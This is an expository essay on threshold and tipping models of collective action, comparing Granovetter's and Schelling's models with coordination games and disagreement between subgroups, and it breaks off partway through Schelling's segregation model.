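# Threshold and tipping models of collective action, compared with disagreement between subgroups

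## Two reasons a group may fail to act together

Sociologists and game theorists use threshold and tipping models to explain how groups come to act together, why they often fail to, and why they sometimes change course abruptly. The models start from the fact that many people will join a strike or riot, or adopt a new custom, only if enough others do. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Thomas Schelling developed the best-known of these models in the 1970s. A competing explanation for why groups fail to act together is subgroup disagreement, in which people who are all willing to act still do not act together because parts of the group rank the possible joint outcomes differently.

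Workers at a factory may all dislike the conditions and still not strike. One possible reason is that each would walk out only after seeing thirty colleagues do so, and nobody will be among the first thirty. Another is that half of them want higher pay and the other half want shorter hours, and neither half will give up wages for the other's demand. An outside observer would see no strike in either case, but the workers would respond differently to a report that forty people had already left. If they were waiting for one another, the report could lead everyone else to walk out. If they disagreed about the demand, it might have little effect until they heard which demand the forty had left for.

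Both reasons can apply to the same workforce, which is partly why the subject is difficult. It helps to consider them separately first, in the smallest setting where each can occur, with two people and two choices.

### Waiting for the other: the stag hunt

An equilibrium is a state, good or bad, in which nobody gains by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. A factory where nobody strikes can be in equilibrium even if every worker would prefer that they all strike, because a worker who walks out alone loses a day's pay and changes nothing.

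The standard model of this predicament comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them could catch a passing hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, assigns payoffs to a version with two hunters. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who goes after the stag gets 4 if the other does too, and nothing otherwise. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the hunter choosing the row and the second is the other hunter's payoff.

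| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

There are two equilibria. If the other hunts stag, stag is the better reply (4 against 3), and if the other hunts hare, hare is better (3 against 0). Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, so they don't disagree about the goal, but hunting stag is risky. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p* expects 4*p* from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is the better choice only when *p* is above three quarters. As Skyrms observes, a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either will hunt hare. In a threshold model, each hunter has a threshold of one, meaning that each joins only once the other has, so both may wait forever.

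Acting together is harder for larger groups. David Hume wrote that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people cannot. Calculation supports him if every person is needed. If the payoffs stay the same but the hunt requires ten people, and each of the others turns up independently with the same probability, joining is worthwhile only if that probability is above about 97 per cent. With a thousand people, it has to be above 99.97 per cent. Few strikes need every worker, though. When a partial turnout is enough, people can differ in how large a turnout they require before joining. The classic example is Granovetter's crowd of 100, in which each person has a different threshold.

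A group also does not drift out of the bad equilibrium on its own. Skyrms considered populations in which behaviour shifts gradually toward whatever currently does best. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hunting hare does best, so the population slides back to all hare-hunting. With a little random experimentation, the population moves between the all-stag and all-hare states, but it still spends nearly all its time hunting hare. Skyrms took this as a sign that the models were missing something, since people in experiments do hunt stag when it is risky, and social contracts do form.

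### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is probably the most familiar game in game theory, and people can be too quick to see it wherever a group fails to act. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. A robber who confesses while the other stays silent goes free. If both stay silent, they get token sentences, and if both confess, they get harsher ones. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if they had both stayed silent.

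In the prisoner's dilemma with Skyrms's numbers, two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the partner gets 1. Each player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a player who believes the other's promise to hunt stag wants to hunt stag too, but a prisoner who believes the other's promise to cooperate has at least as much reason to defect as before.

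Some strikes are like this. If everyone will get the raise, and one more striker barely changes the odds of winning it, each worker does best to keep working and let the others lose the wages. Reassuring workers about turnout won't help. But the same workers meet again tomorrow, and that can change the game. Skyrms worked through a case in which the prisoner's dilemma has a 60 per cent chance of being repeated after each round. A player can either always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then retaliate by defecting from then on. Two retaliators earn 7.5 each over the whole run. Someone who always defects earns 7 against a retaliator, who earns 4. Two constant defectors earn 5 each. Each strategy is now the best reply to itself, which makes the game a stag hunt. So the waiting problem is more common than it appears from a single day's payoffs.

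### Wanting different things: the battle of the sexes

The stag hunt is one kind of coordination game, a situation in which people do best by matching each other's choices and more than one match is stable. In another kind, the players prefer different matches. Schelling (1960) gave an example in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Two people, A and B, each choose heads or tails without talking. A match on heads pays $3 to A and $2 to B, a match on tails pays $2 to A and $3 to B, and a mismatch pays neither of them anything.

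| | B chooses heads | B chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses heads** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses tails** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes, after a textbook couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. There are again two equilibria, but neither is better for both players. Trust does not solve the problem, because A may be sure that B wants to match and still not know whether B will give way or hold out for tails.

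A shared coin toss can help a couple who want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), if they go to the same restaurant, the one who prefers it gets 2 points and the other gets 1. If they miss each other, neither gets anything. If each randomises privately, in the proportions that leave neither with a reason to change, each can expect only two thirds of a point, because they often end up in different places. If they let one coin decide for both, each can expect one and a half points. The couple need a procedure for choosing between the outcomes, whereas the hunters needed assurance that the other would turn up.

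With two players, a mismatch never lasts if they can see each other's choices, since each would rather give in than get nothing. A split outcome between subgroups can be stable, though, if members deal mostly with others in their own subgroup, because each subgroup can then keep to its preferred choice and still do tolerably well.

### Conventions and focal points

When people play the same coordination game repeatedly, they usually settle on one of its equilibria and stay there. The philosopher David Lewis called such a stable, shared choice a convention if it could have been different. For example, everyone in the United States drives on the right, and each driver has good reason to as long as the others do, but driving on the left would have worked just as well. Lewis also required that everyone have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of choices. But according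 to *Convention for One*, a short philosophical paper on Lewis's account, many researchers in his tradition also study conventions under partial conflict of interest. That extension is needed to describe a custom that one part of a population follows but would gladly exchange for another.

People facing a coordination game for the first time have no custom to guide them. To find out what they do instead, Schelling asked an admittedly unscientific sample of people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they had not arranged a place or time and could not communicate. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain the choice of a railway station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, meaning the outcome people expect each other to choose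 because it stands out, and suggested that poets might be better than logicians at finding one. Grand Central works because each person thinks the other will think of it, even though many other places would be just as good for meeting.

He thought crowds depended on the same thing. Would-be rioters need to know when to act so that none of them acts alone, and if the police have removed the leaders, a public incident can serve as the signal. This matters a good deal for people with thresholds, because an event that everyone sees, and knows everyone else has seen, can change everyone's expectations at once.

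Schelling believed that focal points often settle disagreements too, since the player whom the obvious choice disfavours would still rather match than get nothing. In his heads-or-tails game with unequal prizes, 16 of 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's, although heads was the worse match for B. If every A is paired with every B, they match only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for independent coin tosses. Under the same pairing, the A's could expect about $1.66 each and the B's $1.25, which is what the B's would have expected if everyone had chosen at random. When the prizes were equal, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so about 75 per cent of pairs would match.

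Later experiments have given less support to Schelling's optimism about focal points. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that conspicuous labels often produced coordination when payoffs were equal but lost much of their effect when payoffs differed even slightly. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, found that making the focal point more obvious helped but did not fully restore coordination. Pairs of students had to choose the same slice of a pie in which one slice was red and the rest white. With eleven slices and equal payoffs, two randomly chosen players could be expected to match 85 per cent of the time. When one player earned slightly more on the red slice and the other slightly more on a particular white one (10.1 against 10), the figure fell to 61 per cent. Larger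 differences lowered it only to 57 per cent. With just two slices, where red stood out least, players with conflicting payoffs matched about half the time.

A second experiment in the same paper had a more hopeful result. Each participant saw all four versions of the pie, and these participants chose red markedly more often, whether or not there was a conflict. The researchers suggest that people learned from the eleven-slice pie how the odd slice was useful and applied that to the other versions.

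Coordination can also fail without conflict or risk. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, paid students $5 if they and a counterpart picked the same item from a list of three. When the list was two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 per cent picked Tianjin, the odd one out. When it was Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, their choices split almost evenly. Yet 92 per cent of another group, asked to pick the item that was different, chose Shanghai. The students could identify the odd one out but did not think to use it when famous names drew their attention. A real group might fail to act for the same reason, even if everyone is willing and nobody much minds which option is chosen.

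### The question for real groups

The outcome alone is a poor guide to which mechanism made a group stall, split or suddenly move. A group can split even when its subgroups don't disagree about which outcome is better. In one of Skyrms's models, everyone has the same payoffs and nobody prefers the hare equilibrium, but people learn whom to deal with faster than they change what they hunt. The population can then divide permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters who never meet.

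A sudden change in behavior is also an unreliable sign that people had been waiting for enough others to act. In another of Schelling's problems, one player has lost $16 and another has found it. The owner offers a $2 reward, the finder demands half, and both will lose the money unless they write down compatible claims. A respected mediator then suggests a $5 reward to each of them separately. All fifteen people who answered, whether as owner or finder, wrote down the mediator's division. The suggestion ended the deadlock in one step without changing anyone's preferences, and nobody needed to see a crowd form first. Someone who saw only the deadlock and then the agreement could easily have thought that a threshold had been crossed.

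## Granovetter's model: from individual thresholds to the size of a riot

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) devised a way to calculate how many people would join a riot, given each person's threshold. Riots were his running example, but he meant the method to apply to any choice between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many people choose each one, such as whether to go on strike or leave a boring lecture.

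Joining a riot becomes safer as the riot grows, because each rioter's chance of arrest falls. Someone with little to gain from rioting, or much to lose from an arrest, will therefore hold back until many others have joined. Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the level of participation at which the person thinks the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. Instigators have a threshold of zero and will riot alone, while people who would never riot get a threshold of 100 per cent. Politics, temperament and job security affect the decision only by raising or lowering this threshold. For example, teachers without tenure would probably have higher strike thresholds than tenured teachers.

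### The recursion and its graph

Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share rioting at time t. If 60 per cent of the crowd are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or lower will be rioting at the next step, and nobody else will. The new share is therefore F(60%). In general:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The calculation starts with nobody rioting. F(0) gives the share of instigators, F of that share gives the next level of participation, and so on until participation stops changing at a level r where F(r) = r. At that level, the people willing to riot are exactly those already rioting. Nobody leaves the riot in this version, so participation can't go up and down forever.

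The same calculation can be done on a graph that shows F as a curve, with participation on the horizontal axis and a 45-degree line from the bottom left corner to the top right. Where the curve lies above the line, more people are willing to riot than are rioting, so the riot grows. We can trace this growth by moving up from the current level of participation to the curve, across to the line, up to the curve again, and so on until the curve and the line meet.

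If people can also leave, a meeting point is stable when the curve passes from above the line to below it as participation rises. A few extra people who join there will drop out again because the crowd is still too small for them, and a few who leave will return because the remaining crowd is large enough for them. When the curve passes from below the line to above it, the meeting point is unstable because a small change in either direction grows. The critical mass lies at such a point. Fontanari's (2026) *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* uses an equivalent test, in which a meeting point is stable if the slope of F there is less than 1 and unstable if it is more than 1.

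Because the model starts from zero, the riot stops at the lowest stable crossing, even if there is a much higher one that everybody would stick to once there. Schelling, working on similar models in the same years, looked for all the equilibria a group could have. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, an undated survey of this literature, starting from zero brought out how a slight change in a group's make-up can greatly change where it ends up, which Schelling had not emphasised.

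### Crowds that look alike

A hundred people are milling around in a square. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the cascade continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters and there is only one, so the riot ends. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens looking on while a demented troublemaker broke a window. He concluded that it is hazardous to infer what a crowd's members were like from what the crowd did.

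Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the mean fixed at 25, and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread. As the spread increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes about 12.2. With still wider spreads, the number declines toward 50, because half of the crowd would then riot even if nobody else did and the other half would never riot.

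The graph shows why. For a normal distribution, F is an S-shaped curve that can meet the 45-degree line three times, and a riot starting from zero stops at the lowest meeting point. As the spread widens, the lower two points move closer together. At 12.2 they merge into a single point where the curve just touches the line, and above 12.2 the only meeting point is near the top.

Just past the jump, the riot can start very slowly. With a standard deviation of 12.5, the recursion gives 2 per cent participation in the first round, just under 8 per cent after ten rounds and 14 per cent after fifteen. Four rounds later nearly everyone is rioting. With a standard deviation of 12, participation stalls at about 4 per cent, but during the first few rounds the two crowds would be hard to tell apart.

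In the third example, 1 per cent of a city's population has each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and crowds of 100 gather at random. The chance that a crowd contains no instigator is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The chance that it contains exactly one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1 per cent is about 14 per cent. So by chance alone, about half of all crowds would have no rioter or just one, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's population exactly.

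Two cities with identical populations could therefore have very different histories. Granovetter used this to reinterpret Spilerman's research on American racial disorders of the 1960s, which found that the size of a city's black population was by far the best predictor of how many disorders it had. A larger city could have more disorders even if its people were no angrier, because it has more gatherings that could turn into riots. If every gathering has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one gathering has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a large riot, but a city with ten gatherings has only a 35 per cent chance.

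### What the model assumes

Each person in the model has only two options, joining or not joining. The model can't represent a worker who would strike for higher pay but not for shorter hours, unless someone has already settled what the strike is about.

The model assumes that the net benefit of joining crosses zero only once as participation grows, from negative to positive, though it can otherwise rise and fall. Some choices break this rule. A traveller may avoid an empty restaurant because it is probably bad, and a packed one because the wait is too long. A cautious rioter might join when half the crowd has and leave when 90 per cent have, fearing that such a large riot will bring reprisals. The recursion can still calculate participation when people behave this way, but participation may never settle at a fixed level.

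The model also assumes that everyone sees everyone else and counts them equally. Real riots are more scattered. The 1965 riot in Watts, Los Angeles, involved more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days, according to one study. People also pay more attention to their friends than to strangers. Granovetter gave the example of someone with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd where 48 people are rioting and 52 are not. If this person knows 20 of them, 15 of whom are rioting, and friends count double, the riot seems to include 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. In simulations, adding friendships usually reduced the staircase crowd from 100 rioters to one. The altered crowd, which had one rioter without friendships, rarely gained more than five or ten rioters when they were added.

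Finally, thresholds must stay the same until the process ends. A threshold is specific to a situation, so a person may have a different one at the next riot. But Granovetter saw no need to assume that members of a lynch mob change character, since people with constant thresholds can behave very differently as the number of others taking part changes. Thresholds are hard to measure in advance, and he could cite only one early test, on the spread of birth control in Korean villages.

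Even accurately measured thresholds might reveal little about people's dispositions. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues, 2019) simulates people who respond only to their own contacts and all follow the same rule, such as joining once more than half of those contacts have. Their thresholds still vary widely when measured against the whole population, because their contacts join at different times. The paper also changes the recursion to include people who always act and people who never do. If A people always act and C people might, the number acting at the next step is A + C × F, with F evaluated at the number currently acting. A movement can then stop at an intermediate size, whereas a bell curve of thresholds usually leads to almost nobody or almost everybody acting.

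### What one number per person leaves out

For 100 people with two options each, a payoff table like the one for the stag hunt would need about 10 to the power of 30 entries. Granovetter replaced the table with 100 numbers, one threshold for each person, which let him model people who differ from one another and decide in sequence. Both features were difficult to model in game-theoretic accounts of crowds at the time, such as the sociologist Richard Berk's.

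The drawback is that a threshold does not indicate which outcome a person prefers. Consider two workers who would each strike once 30 colleagues had. One wants the strike but can't risk being among the first few to walk out. The other would rather there were no strike, but would hate to be known as a strikebreaker once 30 people were outside. They behave identically at every level of turnout, but given a choice between a full strike and none, the first would choose the strike and the second would choose none.

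Granovetter's own example came from David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of them did not think stealing was right, or even particularly want to do it, but a boy who held back after others had joined lost status, so their thresholds for stealing cars were low. A researcher who knew only the thresholds could predict the thefts, but would have to ask the boys, as Matza did, to learn that most of them might have been happier without stealing.

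Two subgroups can have the same distribution of thresholds even if they rank the possible outcomes in opposite ways, so correctly predicting turnout from thresholds is not evidence that the participants wanted the same thing.

### When one instigator is not enough

Many of the random crowds failed to riot because they had no instigator. Fontanari analysed crowds that have exactly one instigator and in which everyone else has a random threshold.

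In a crowd of N people, a riot stops at exactly k if two conditions hold. The instigator and k − 1 others must form an unbroken chain, with enough people already rioting at each point to bring in someone new. Everyone outside the chain must have a threshold above k. If Q(k) is the probability that a particular set of k − 1 people completes such a chain, the probability of a riot of size k is:

P(k) = (ways of choosing k − 1 people from N − 1) × Q(k) × [1 − F(k/N)]^(N − k)

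Q(k) can be calculated from the smaller cases. A chain that fails to reach k must stop at some smaller size, so Q(k) is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities of stopping at each smaller size.

When every threshold is equally likely, the formula gives an instigator in a crowd of 100 a 37 per cent chance of staying alone and only a 1 per cent chance of being joined by everyone. The average riot has about 12 people. In a crowd of 10,000 it has about 125, so the average share falls from 12 per cent to little more than 1 per cent. In general, this share shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the crowd size, N. The staircase crowd, with exactly one person at each threshold, is therefore a very misleading guide to what to expect from a population with evenly spread thresholds.

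In a large population, the number of people with thresholds close to zero matters most. Suppose F(x), the share of people whose thresholds are at or below x, is the square root of x. When 1 per cent are active, 10 per cent are willing to be. Once those 10 per cent are active, 32 per cent are willing, and the cascade continues until it includes everyone. If F(x) is x squared instead, only one person in 10,000 is willing when 1 per cent are active, and the cascade stops.

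Fontanari also considered populations with a lasting group of very reluctant people, where a cascade can stop partway. As the number of easily moved people increases, participation first appears very gradually, without a jump. In one such population, at the point where large cascades become possible, the average riot had only about 1.2 people, including the instigator, regardless of population size.

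If very low and very high thresholds are both rare, as in many bell-shaped distributions, inaction and full participation are both stable. A lone instigator can't move a large population from inaction to full participation, so a fixed share of its members would have to start together. Granovetter's bell-curve crowd didn't need this coordinated start past the jump in riot size, because about 2 per cent of its members would riot alone.

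### People who act out of turn

In all of these versions, someone whose threshold is one person short will wait for ever. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, allowed for some randomness. If T is a person's threshold and L the current turnout, both in per cent, the probability of taking part at the next step is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

The probability of taking part is one half when turnout equals the threshold, and a larger m makes behaviour more predictable. With m = 0.2, a person whose threshold is one point above current turnout takes part 45 per cent of the time. This falls to 12 per cent when the threshold is ten points above turnout, and to about 0.25 per cent when it is thirty points above. People can also drop out after joining.

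Randomness in individual decisions can make a crowd's behavior easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko simulated 100 crowds of 100 people, with thresholds drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, the point at which the size of the riot jumps. Without randomness, about a quarter of the crowds reached almost full participation and the rest failed. With randomness, essentially all of them reached full participation within about 25 steps. A gap in the thresholds no longer stopped a cascade permanently, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was reached.

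The randomness is larger than the average error of 3 per cent suggests, because people near their thresholds behave almost as if they were tossing a coin. On average, this has the same effect as spreading the thresholds more widely. With m = 0.2, the effective standard deviation rises from 12.2 to about 15, well past the jump. Much of the new predictability therefore comes from moving the crowds away from the point where they were most sensitive.

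The outcome depends heavily on crowd size. Crowds of 1,000, with thresholds scaled up to match, all reached full participation in about ten steps. Crowds of ten remained hard to predict, because a small group has larger gaps between thresholds and fewer people whose thresholds might happen to fill them.

Randomness also helped some groups that had too few instigators to start on their own, because sometimes a person acted early and set off a cascade. This made these groups less predictable but more likely to act. In the simulations, randomness never prevented a cascade that would have succeeded without it. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that a protest's unexpected failure is more likely to be explained by who was in the crowd, and an unexpected success by someone acting out of character. They had no data from real protests to test this.

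### Who knows whose threshold

Granovetter's rioters respond to what they see others doing, but people planning a revolt may have to decide before anyone else has acted. Chwe (1999), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, modelled people who learn one another's thresholds by talking and revolt only if they are certain that enough others will.

Suppose four people, Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee, live around a square and talk only to their neighbours on either side. Each will revolt if two others do. Ann talks to Ben and Dee, so she knows that three people, including herself, are willing, which is enough. But she knows nothing about Cal. If Cal were someone who would never revolt, Ben would need both Ann and Dee, and Ben has never talked to Dee. Ann therefore can't be sure that Ben will act. The same reasoning applies to the others, so all four stay at home.

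If the four links instead connect Ann, Ben and Cal to one another and Dee to only one of them, Ann, Ben and Cal revolt and Dee stays at home. The three have common knowledge of their willingness, meaning that each knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on. In the square, everyone knew that enough people were willing, but nobody could count on the others to act on it. Without a public incident like those Schelling described, common knowledge has to come from small circles in which everybody talks to everybody.

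Such circles can combine into larger movements. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe 2000) shows that the sparsest networks that still allow everyone to act sort people into stages, from initial adopters to late ones. Through communication, people in each stage learn about the earlier stages and gain common knowledge within their own.

Chwe also concluded that simple threshold models overstate how fragile collective action is. In those models, later joiners learn about earlier ones but earlier joiners never learn about later ones, so removing the first person in the chain stops everything. With two-way communication, people who each need company can start together. For example, in Granovetter's crowd with one rioter, two members have a threshold of 2. If each knows the other's threshold, they can join at the same moment, and each then sees two other rioters, the instigator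 and the other newcomer. There are now three rioters, so the person with threshold 3 joins, and the riot grows to 100.

### Groups that can move together

People often do make such decisions together. During the labour unrest of the 1830s in England, villagers met in beer houses to agree on joining the next day's protests. Reich (2026) cites this example in *The Architecture of Social Networks and the Diffusion of Innovations*, which adds joint decisions to a threshold model. In this model, a person adopts a new behaviour once more than a certain share of their contacts have adopted it. A group that can decide together adopts the behaviour if more than that share of each member's contacts would then have adopted it.

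In Reich's simplest example there are eight people in two groups of four. Each person has a link to the other three in their own group and one link to the other group. Only the first group can make joint decisions. In a second version of the network, some people have weaker ties within their group and stronger ties across. The number of people who end up adopting depends on both the network and the threshold:

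| | Threshold of 30 per cent | Threshold of 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly closed groups** | 4 adopt | 4 adopt |
| **More ties across groups** | 8 adopt | 0 adopt |

With closed groups, the first four can adopt together at either threshold, because three quarters of each person's contacts are in the group. The behaviour then stops spreading, because only a quarter of each remaining person's contacts have adopted it. With more ties across groups, the behaviour spreads easily at the lower threshold. At the higher threshold it never starts, because two members of the first group would have only five eighths of their contacts adopting with them. Reich found more generally that concentrating ties within groups hinders a behaviour that needs few adopters around each person and helps one that needs many.

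Chwe's simulations seem to show the opposite, since close-knit ties were better for revolt when thresholds were low and scattered acquaintances were better when thresholds were high. The results differ because Chwe's thresholds are numbers of people in the whole population, while Reich's are shares of a person's own contacts. A small circle can include nearly all of a person's contacts, but it can't supply fifteen rebels, however close its members are. Which result applies to a real group therefore depends on whether people want safety in numbers or agreement among their friends.

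Like Skyrms's stag and hare hunters, Reich's closed groups can stay divided even though everyone in them has the same preferences. According to *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017), a group can keep up a behaviour of its own exactly when every member has at least the threshold share of their friends inside the group and every outsider has less than that share inside it.

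Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024), in *Network Threshold Games*, allowed any mixture of thresholds on any network. Such a game always has a smallest and a largest equilibrium. If people start from inaction and each responds only to what others are already doing, they reach the smallest. To find the largest, one starts with everyone taking part and repeatedly removes anyone who doesn't have enough company to want to stay. This leaves a core in which everyone has enough support from the rest. For the crowd with two people at threshold 2, the smallest equilibrium is one rioter and the largest is 100.

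The core can be sensitive to small changes. In one example, cutting the strength of a single link from 2 to 1 did not change the largest equilibrium, but cutting it further to 0.98 made three people drop out.

When everyone gains from each additional participant, the largest equilibrium is best for everyone. Groups will reach it if their members are free to make agreements with each other, or if they choose in sequence and can foresee how those after them will respond. But the reluctant striker, who joins only to avoid being known as a strikebreaker, is worse off with each additional colleague who walks out, and the largest equilibrium may be the worst outcome.

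## Schelling's models: payoffs that depend on numbers, and neighbourhoods that tip

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) studies either-or choices whose payoffs depend on how many other people choose each option. It opens with a case from 1969, when *Newsweek* looked into why so few professional hockey players wore helmets after a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Players mentioned vanity, ridicule and the belief that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind.

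Granovetter took each person's threshold as given. Schelling started with the payoffs that cause people to have thresholds, so he could distinguish between situations with different payoffs even when the same number of people wore helmets.

### Two payoff curves and the number k

In a graph of Schelling's model, the horizontal axis shows the number of people who cooperate. One curve shows what a person gets by cooperating, and another shows what a person gets by not cooperating. Schelling began with the simplest case, in which everyone has the same two curves.

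One of his examples, a prisoner's dilemma with many players, was a fleet of whalers that would all benefit from a limit on the catch. If X is the share of boats that keep to the limit, a boat that ignores it earns 3X, because it profits from the others' restraint, and a boat that keeps to it earns 3X − 1. The two payoff lines are parallel, so ignoring the limit always earns one unit more. Every boat therefore ignores it and earns nothing, although each would earn 2 if they all kept to it.

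Schelling used k for the size of the smallest coalition whose members do better by cooperating than they would if nobody cooperated. In a fleet of 100 boats with these payoffs, k is 34. Each of the 34 would earn 0.02 instead of nothing, while the other 66 would earn 1.02 each. The coalition would need some way to keep its members cooperating, because any of them could earn more by leaving.

The size of k can depend on how many people stay outside the coalition. If some whalers limit their catch, enough boats hunting without limit would leave them with no gain, however many whalers joined the coalition. If the whalers want a lighthouse instead, a coalition large enough to split the cost can ignore the others who use the light.

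Now suppose cooperating becomes more rewarding as more people do it, so that a cooperator earns 5X − 1 and everyone else still earns 3X.

| Share cooperating | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| **0 per cent** | −1 | 0 |
| **20 per cent** | 0 | 0.6 |
| **50 per cent** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **100 per cent** | 4 | 3 |

These lines cross at 50 per cent. Each person does better by cooperating above that level and by not cooperating below it. The two stable outcomes are that nobody cooperates or that everybody does, and the tipping point lies between them. The critical mass is just over half the group, but k is about a fifth. A coalition of 30 per cent would benefit its members, but it would not attract anyone else and its members would be tempted to leave. A coalition of 60 per cent would need no enforcement and would soon include everyone.

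The size of the group can determine which of these situations it faces. Suppose the payoffs in the table depend on the number of people cooperating rather than the percentage, so that 20 per cent becomes 20 people. A group of 100 has two stable outcomes. In a group of 40, each person gets 1 if everyone cooperates, but would get more by not cooperating, however many others cooperate, so the group is in a prisoner's dilemma. A group of 15 can't gain from cooperation. Schelling concluded that the many-person prisoner's dilemma was often just a situation with two stable outcomes and too few people to reach the second.

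The hockey players' reasons for not wearing helmets imply different payoff curves. If a helmet always makes a player less effective than a bareheaded opponent, the curves may never cross, and the league would have to enforce a helmet rule permanently. If players mainly fear ridicule, that fear should shrink as helmets spread, and the rule could lapse once most players had changed. A rule can also change the payoffs directly. Schelling remarked that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires. Personal resolve was less effective than a rule. Don Awrey told *Newsweek* that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that viewers of Boston television knew he did not.

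The payoff curves for daylight saving have a different shape. People do best when everyone keeps the same time and worst when the population is evenly divided, whichever time they keep themselves. Someone on daylight saving time can cope with everyone else being on standard time, but not with half the shops and offices having changed when people can't remember which ones. Everyone can therefore be worse off in a split population than under either uniform time, even the one they like less.

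Schelling also sketched cases with three options in which the middle one gets a group past the tipping point. People move to the middle option while few others have changed, and this makes the third option attractive. Everyone eventually ends up at the third option.

### Every equilibrium, or the one reached from zero

Real players have different payoffs because some are vainer or more frightened than others. A player's threshold is the number of other players wearing helmets at which the payoff curve for wearing one rises above the curve for going without. Counting the players in the league whose thresholds are at or below each number gives the running total of the threshold distribution, F. Schelling compared F with the same 45-degree line that Granovetter used.

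F does not show how strongly people prefer one option to the other. A low threshold may belong to someone who benefits greatly from other people's cooperation or to someone who loses little by cooperating alone. We can find the equilibria from F alone, but we need the payoffs to tell which one leaves the group best off.

In his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, Schelling grouped many such cases under the term critical mass, which he borrowed from nuclear physics. In each case, an activity sustains itself once it passes a certain level and dies out below it. In one of his examples, a seminar collapses because attendance is disappointing, although many of those who stopped coming would have stayed if enough others had.

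Granovetter's recursion finds the level of participation a group reaches when it starts from zero, whereas Schelling looked for every level at which participation could settle. In a league where nobody will be the first to wear a helmet, both methods find the outcome in which nobody wears one. Schelling's also shows whether there is a second stable outcome in which nearly everyone wears one, which the league needs to know before it tries a temporary rule.

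Schelling's approach doesn't determine which equilibrium a group will reach. He called the equilibria only "potential" because he had left out the order and timing of choices, what people know about each other and whether they can change their minds. The starting point matters too, and for many groups it is not zero; an established neighbourhood, for example, starts out full.

### The bounded neighbourhood

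Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, had already applied similar reasoning to two groups at once. He wanted to know how much racial segregation could result from households making separate decisions. He set aside organised discrimination and differences in income, without claiming that they mattered less.

Schelling's bounded-neighbourhood model describes an area with a fixed boundary. Everyone, black or white, would like to live there as long as the ratio of the other group to their own stays within a personal limit. People leave if the ratio exceeds their limit and move in if it doesn't, so the least tolerant leave first and the most tolerant enter first. Schelling called the ordered list of these limits a tolerance schedule, which is a threshold distribution for leaving.

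In his first example there are 100 white people. The most tolerant will accept two black residents for every white one, the median person will accept equal numbers, and the least tolerant will accept no black residents at all. The limits fall in a straight line from one extreme to the other. If W white people live in the area, all of them will be content as long as the number of black residents is no higher than:

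2W × (1 − W/100)

For 25 white residents this gives 37.5, for 50 it gives 50, for 75 it gives 37.5 again, and for 100 it gives zero, so the curve is an arch. A larger white population can accept more black residents at any given ratio, but it also includes less tolerant people, and eventually their lower limits outweigh the effect of the larger population.

The 50 black people have the same range of limits. If B of them live in the area, they will all be content with up to 2B × (1 − B/50) white residents. This arch is smaller and peaks at 25 white residents.

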